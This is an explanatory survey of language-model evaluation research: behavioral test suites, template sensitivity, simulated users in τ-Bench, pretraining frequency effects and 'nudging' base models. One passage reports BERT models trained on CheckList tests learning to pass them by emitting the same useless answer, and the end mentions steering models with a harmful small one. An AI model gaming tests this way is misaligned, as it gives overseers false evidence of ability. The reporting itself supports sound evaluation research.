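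The largest study of this kind used invariance-style tests, which check that related inputs get suitably related outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports about 550,000 of them on three models, with an average failure rate of 18% and a low of 14% for GPT-4. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). If that share held throughout, the real failure rate would be nearer 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the test and the task, so a high failure rate on one test means little until someone has read a sample of the failures.

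### Passing the tests without having the ability

A model that passes every test in a suite may still lack the ability they are meant to test. Ribeiro and colleagues made this point about fairness, noting that when the three commercial services rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, this showed only that they weren't unfair enough to fail such a simple test. The suites also have gaps. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) notes that CheckList's sentiment suite tests whether changing a person's name affects the output, but not whether changing an organization's name does.

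The gaps matter more once developers train on the tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth took BERT models that already did their tasks well and trained them further on part of CheckList's published suites. The models did much better on new cases of the tests they had trained on, but less well on types of test they hadn't seen. The reading model did worst. It passed nearly all the tests, but the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models had learned to pass invariance tests by giving the same useless answer, such as the first word of the passage or a full stop, whenever an input looked like an invariance test or an ordinary question.

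Mixing ordinary questions into the training brought the reading model back to 85.5%, but it still did worse on unfamiliar kinds of test than on familiar ones. The same pattern appeared with HateCheck, a suite by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) that tests hate speech detectors on 29 behaviors. In *Checking HateCheck* (2022), Luz de Araujo and Roth trained detectors on some classes of its tests and found that performance fell on the classes they had left out. Published tests can also end up in a language model's pretraining corpus, the large body of text it is first trained on. This is another reason to take that corpus into account when evaluating models.

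Tests can contain errors too. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the published Quora suite labeled pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates, so a model that correctly told them apart would fail those tests.

### When the wording of a template changes

A template can produce 10,000 sentences, but they all share one structure. Singh's group studied how much that structure affects the results. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took templates that other researchers had used to measure social bias in four tasks and reworded them by hand, keeping the meaning similar. For instance, they changed the tense or switched from active to passive. Other specialists reviewed the new versions. The group then measured the bias of RoBERTa models with both the original and the reworded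 templates.

For sentiment, they made 40 new versions of seven templates, such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]", and checked whether the model scored sentences about men and women differently. Thirteen of the 40 led to a different conclusion from the original. Nine no longer showed a statistically significant bias toward men, three gained one, and one switched to favoring women. A small change in the scores can remove statistical significance, so "13 of 40" probably overstates the instability.

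The fill-in-the-blank results are harder to explain away. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model associated 21% of negative traits more with men than with women. The figure was 71% with "was" instead of "is", and 3% with "can be described as". It averaged 55% over the four new versions of the template, 162% higher than with the original. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one of the two measures of bias shrank by 81%. A researcher who tried only one wording could have reached a very different conclusion depending on which one they chose.

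These experiments used a 2019 model and measured bias, but wording still affects other kinds of tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy changed dramatically when a negation was written as a prefix instead of with "not". The obvious remedy is to write several templates for each behavior and report how much the results vary between them.

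### Simulated customers

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, need a different kind of test. A customer-service agent has to hold a conversation, and hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive, so many benchmarks use another language model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which Singh co-wrote, tested whether these simulated customers are good substitutes for people.

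They used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests such as returning an order. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in exactly the right state and tells the customer everything required. The agent was always GPT-4o. The researchers first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from no successes to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people each, and the other had 22.

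The choice of simulator affected the agent's success rate even before any people took part. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers calculated a calibration error:

Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The error was 15.1 percentage points for Americans. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% of people on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

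Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. Five failures in five attempts may partly reflect bad luck, so a second batch of simulated customers would probably do better on those tasks too. The choice of tasks explains much less of the drop from 60% to 39%, and it can't explain the differences between groups of people, because they all drew on the same 18 tasks.

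| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though this comparison includes the group of 22. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

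The simulated customers also used polite words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. People misunderstood the task or left something out more often than simulated customers did. A developer who relied only on simulations would spend too little time on helping confused customers.

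The study covers one agent, one type of shop and only English. A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-Bench tasks and also found the simulators more cooperative than people. The simulators often rated the agent higher than people did, too. The paper still recommends simulation for quick, repeatable comparisons between models, with separate human tests for any claim about real users.

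### Singh on testing products

In UC Irvine's *AI for Personalized Brand Engagement* (2025), Singh said that academics in his area had been working out how to evaluate language models properly, and that "those ideas carry over into the company", Envive. He told Envive in an interview that businesses see an impressive demonstration and assume the system will perform as well in production, but that it "rarely does".

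In both cases he was speaking as an officer of Envive, whose selling point is AI tailored to each brand. He therefore has a commercial reason to warn against being impressed by demonstrations, and he gave no figures. Still, the warning fits the CheckList results, in which commercial services with many customers failed very simple sentences. He also advised companies to test every possible edge case and to use AI to help evaluate AI. *Lost in Simulation* shows a risk in using AI to evaluate AI in retail conversations, which are Envive's line of business.

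## Pretraining data: how word frequency shapes what models get right

A behavioral test can show that a model fails on certain inputs without showing why. Since 2022, Singh's group has looked for part of the explanation in the pretraining corpus, the text a language model learns from by predicting each next word. Term frequency is how often a given word or number occurs in that corpus.

A pretrained model can often do a new task through few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples before the question without changing the model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did arithmetic this way. Its developers argued that it wasn't just repeating its training data, because phrases such as "NUM1 plus NUM2" were rare there. Singh and his colleagues looked at a simpler statistic, how often the numbers themselves appear.

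### Counting numbers in the Pile

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, started from the idea that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, however common each number is. To test this, they needed models whose training data was public, which ruled out GPT-3. They used three open models from EleutherAI: GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), and GPT-J with 6 billion. All three were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English documents. The researchers counted how often each whole number of fewer than seven digits appeared in it.

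For the question "What is 23 times 18?", whose answer is 414, the researchers counted how often 23 occurs, how often 23 and 18 occur within five words of each other, and how often 23 and 414 do. Their multiplication test paired first numbers below 100 with second numbers from 1 to 50, for a total of 5,000 questions. They gave the model between 0 and 16 solved examples and averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

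They summarized the results as a performance gap:

Δ = Acc(most frequent 10% of terms) − Acc(least frequent 10% of terms)

For multiplication, the gap is the model's average accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers minus its average accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points, so it must have scored at least 77.6% on the most common numbers and at most 22.4% on the least common. When the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number occurs near the answer, the gap was 89.9 points. Accuracy with 24 was more than 20 points higher than with 23. Even the less frequent numbers in this test occur millions of times in the Pile, so neither 23 nor 24 is rare.

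The table gives GPT-J's results with eight examples. For addition and multiplication, the gap is based on the count of the first number. For time conversions, it is based on the count of the number near its unit, such as "24" near "hours". In the tasks marked "#", that symbol replaced "plus" or "times", so the model had to work out the operation from the examples.

| Task | Accuracy | Performance gap (points) |
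|---|---|---|
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 |
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 |
| Addition with "#" | 19.8% | 31.0 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 9.4% | 31.3 |
| Minutes to seconds | 49.9% | 72.1 |
| Hours to minutes | 36.3% | 74.6 |
| Days to hours | 31.0% | 59.1 |
| Weeks to days | 28.6% | 70.6 |
| Months to weeks | 80.9% | 33.8 |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 |

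More examples often widened the gap. In converting minutes to seconds, accuracy rose from 1.3% with no examples to 58.4% with 16, while the gap grew from 0 to 82.7 points, so the examples helped mainly with common numbers. The two smaller models were less accurate at arithmetic, and their correct answers were also concentrated on frequent numbers. Their gaps were smaller than GPT-J's, but low accuracy limits how large a gap can be.

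Some of the gap probably reflects difficulty, since numbers such as 1, 2 and 10 are both very common in text and easy to multiply by. Difficulty is less likely to explain the difference between 23 and 24, which are nearly the same size, but that is only one pair. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and said confounders might remain.

### Did the models only memorize?

Razeghi and colleagues concluded that nobody should claim a model can reason without first showing that its performance is robust to pretraining frequencies. Even equal performance on frequent and rare terms, they wrote, would probably not be enough to prove reasoning. They tested only numerical tasks and left others to future work.

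A notice on UC Irvine's site about the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Yasaman Razeghi & Prof. Sameer Singh* said the paper had shown that these models succeed at reasoning tasks only "because they memorize the dataset". The paper doesn't show this, and some of its results are evidence against it. GPT-J added correctly about 90% of the time, and it converted decades to years almost perfectly for both common and uncommon numbers. The researchers thought the model had probably learned to put a zero at the end of the number, which is all that conversion requires.

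There is also direct evidence against the podcast's version. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They took 5 million documents from the pretraining data and estimated how much each one raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer to a question. Retraining without each document would measure this exactly but would take far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which approximate the result from the model's gradients. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

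For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, it appeared 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger, although the sample contained many of the intermediate steps. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Many of them explained how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas. For the larger model, at least one such document was among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions.

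This looks more like learning a method than retrieving an answer, but it doesn't contradict the 2022 results. Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of mathematics their models got right at least 80% of the time, whereas GPT-J failed most of its multiplications. A model may use a general method where it has learned one and rely on familiar numbers where it hasn't. The documents were also a small sample of the corpus, which could have missed the ones most influential for mathematics. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely, and did not deny that reasoning can depend on pretraining frequencies. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reports a similar split in the Pythia models, which memorized more on tasks that needed knowledge and generalized more on tasks that needed reasoning.

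The 2022 study tested small models. Models in 2026 have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. No corpus contained those proofs, so memorizing answers can't explain them. Frequency could still affect which methods a model knows well and where it makes simple mistakes.

### From correlation to cause

The best test of whether frequency matters is to change the corpus and train a new model on it. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, pointed out that Razeghi and colleagues had shown only a correlation. Retraining was impractical, so they tried to estimate causal effects from existing data. They studied facts instead of arithmetic, using 32 models of the same type as BERT.

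One of their hypotheses was that a model completes "Barack Obama was born in ___" with whichever place occurs most often alongside Obama, ignoring the word "born". For each subject and sentence, they compared the most frequent companion with the next most frequent one. They then adjusted for other variables using a standard formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here X is whether a word is the one that occurs most often with the subject, and Y is whether the model predicts it. Z is how often the two occur together, grouped into five ranges, and "do" means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. By this estimate, being the word that occurs most often with the subject made BERT's base version 18.5 percentage points more likely to predict it. For example, BERT completed "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France", which appears with "Paris" in 31,535 sentences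 of its training data. The estimate is causal only if the researchers accounted for every variable that affects both frequency and prediction, and they acknowledged that nobody can test this.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 163 million parameters from scratch to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times France's area, but France appeared about three times as often in the corpus. Early in training, the models chose whichever country they had seen more often. Later they favored either the first or the last country named in the question, and finally they learned to compare the areas.

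The researchers then selected text that mentioned all countries roughly equally often. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and almost disappeared when they also evened out the practice questions they had added. The models then learned the right comparison sooner. With ordinary text, the preference shrank during training but never vanished. Evening out the mentions also changed the subjects of the documents, which may have affected the results.

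Chan and colleagues found the same order of stages in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text. At the first saved checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The 13-billion and 32-billion models eventually learned to compare countries by area, but the two smaller OLMo-2 models never did. The OLMo-2 evidence is observational, so frequency's causal role is established only for the small non-OLMo models.

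In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) altered training data on a broader scale. They measured how well a corpus matches a benchmark's vocabulary with −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark and P(w) is its share of the corpus, so a lower value means a closer match. They filtered a web corpus to varying degrees and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of the remaining text. Average accuracy on the seven targeted benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in the measure, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary also tend to share its subjects, so the result is stronger evidence for the effect of the corpus as a whole than for the effect of word counts alone.

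### Newer models

Studies of newer models have mostly moved from arithmetic to facts and vocabulary. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether OLMo recalls it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' popularity judgments for 2,000 people, places and other things match how often they are mentioned in pretraining data more closely than they match Wikipedia page views. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) changed the words in test questions and found that models rely on vocabulary familiar from pretraining, though less so in tests of formal linguistic knowledge such as grammar.

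Models trained to reason at length seem less affected by frequency. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found OpenAI's o1 much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task is. But o1 still struggled with rarer tasks when they were hard, and frequency also affected how much text it generated before answering.

In simple arithmetic with two-digit numbers, there is now less room for a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 97.7% to 99.6%, with lower accuracies for four and six digits. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) traces frontier reasoning models' errors in long additions to carrying and to how the software splits numbers into chunks, both of which are distinct from a number's rarity.

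The format of a question can still make a large difference. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), 13 models had a median accuracy of 87.4% on arithmetic problems written in digits, 36.4% on those in English words and 6.8% on those in Italian words. Arithmetic in Italian words is presumably rare in pretraining text, but the study links the differences to how many of a model's internal components the formats share, not to counts in a corpus.

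### Comparing bias with the training data

Comparing a model with its corpus can also mislead. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the gender ratios for occupations in images generated by Stable Diffusion with those in its training images. The model appeared to exaggerate the imbalances considerably, but most of the exaggeration disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the training captions and their prompts. For example, captions often state a person's gender, while the prompts did not. The finding doesn't show that the model is unbiased, since the training images were themselves imbalanced.

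*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024), which Singh co-wrote, tests pairs of sentences that differ only in gender and contain no other words strongly associated with men or women. On two sets of these pairs, 21 language models treated the two versions about equally in only 13% to 34% of cases. A stricter limit on gendered words changed each score by less than 2.5 points, so obvious associations between words can't be the whole explanation.

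A third study, *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025), examines what Mamba language models forget. These models compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct text from that state and checked which words were missing. The smallest model lost 50.8% of numbers, a larger share than for any other part of speech. Numbers were also the rarest in a sample of the pretraining data, at 14 occurrences per distinct number, compared with about 16,000 for words such as "the". The match between rarity and loss isn't perfect, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model also often lost punctuation, which is fairly common by the same measure.

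### Nudging: what alignment training adds

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but often doesn't answer requests properly. Developers then align it, which in this research mainly means training it to follow instructions. They normally repeat this for every size of model, which is very expensive. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) asked whether a small aligned model could instead guide a large base model, with no further training.

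They first compared base models with their aligned versions, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). The models disagreed mostly where the base model was unsure. In one comparison, the top choice had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these positions included more than 80% of the important disagreements.

Nudging uses this pattern as the models write an answer. The large base model writes until the probability of its top choice for the next word falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. In one example, a base model with 70 billion parameters was asked how many of 43 children did not make a basketball team that called back 26. It answered 21 on its own. With nudging, the small model supplied openings such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", and the large model worked through the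 problem and reached the correct answer, 17.

The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks when the prompt contains no solved examples. The large models are 7 to 14 times the size of the small ones.

| Model family | Large base model | Small aligned model | The two with nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
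| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases, only about 10% of the words came from the small model, and many of those were formatting or transitions. A larger nudging model helped little, while a larger base model helped a lot. The best evidence about where the ability comes from is a test that paired models from different families. On school mathematics problems, a small Llama-2 chat model scored 25.5% and the Gemma-2 base model scored 6.7%, but together they scored 65.3%. The small model could not have supplied most of those solutions, so the Gemma model must have learned much of the mathematics needed in pretraining. Its low score on its own mainly reflects a failure to use that ability when prompted.

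This fits the view that pretraining supplies most knowledge and skill, while alignment training teaches a model when and how to use them. But the division is not clean, because aligning the large model directly still added something. Gemma-2's large aligned model scored 85.4% on the same mathematics problems, compared with 74.6% when its small aligned model nudged the base model. A base model may also have low confidence about a fact as well as a greeting, and the small model would then supply the fact.

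Fei and colleagues left open how well nudging works for complicated instructions, and whether it can address hallucination or conflicts between human values. They also noted that developers now use later training to improve mathematics and coding as well as instruction following. Nudging a 2024 base model therefore gives little evidence about how much of a 2026 model's reasoning comes from that later training. Someone could also misuse the method by steering a larger model with a small one trained to be harmful.
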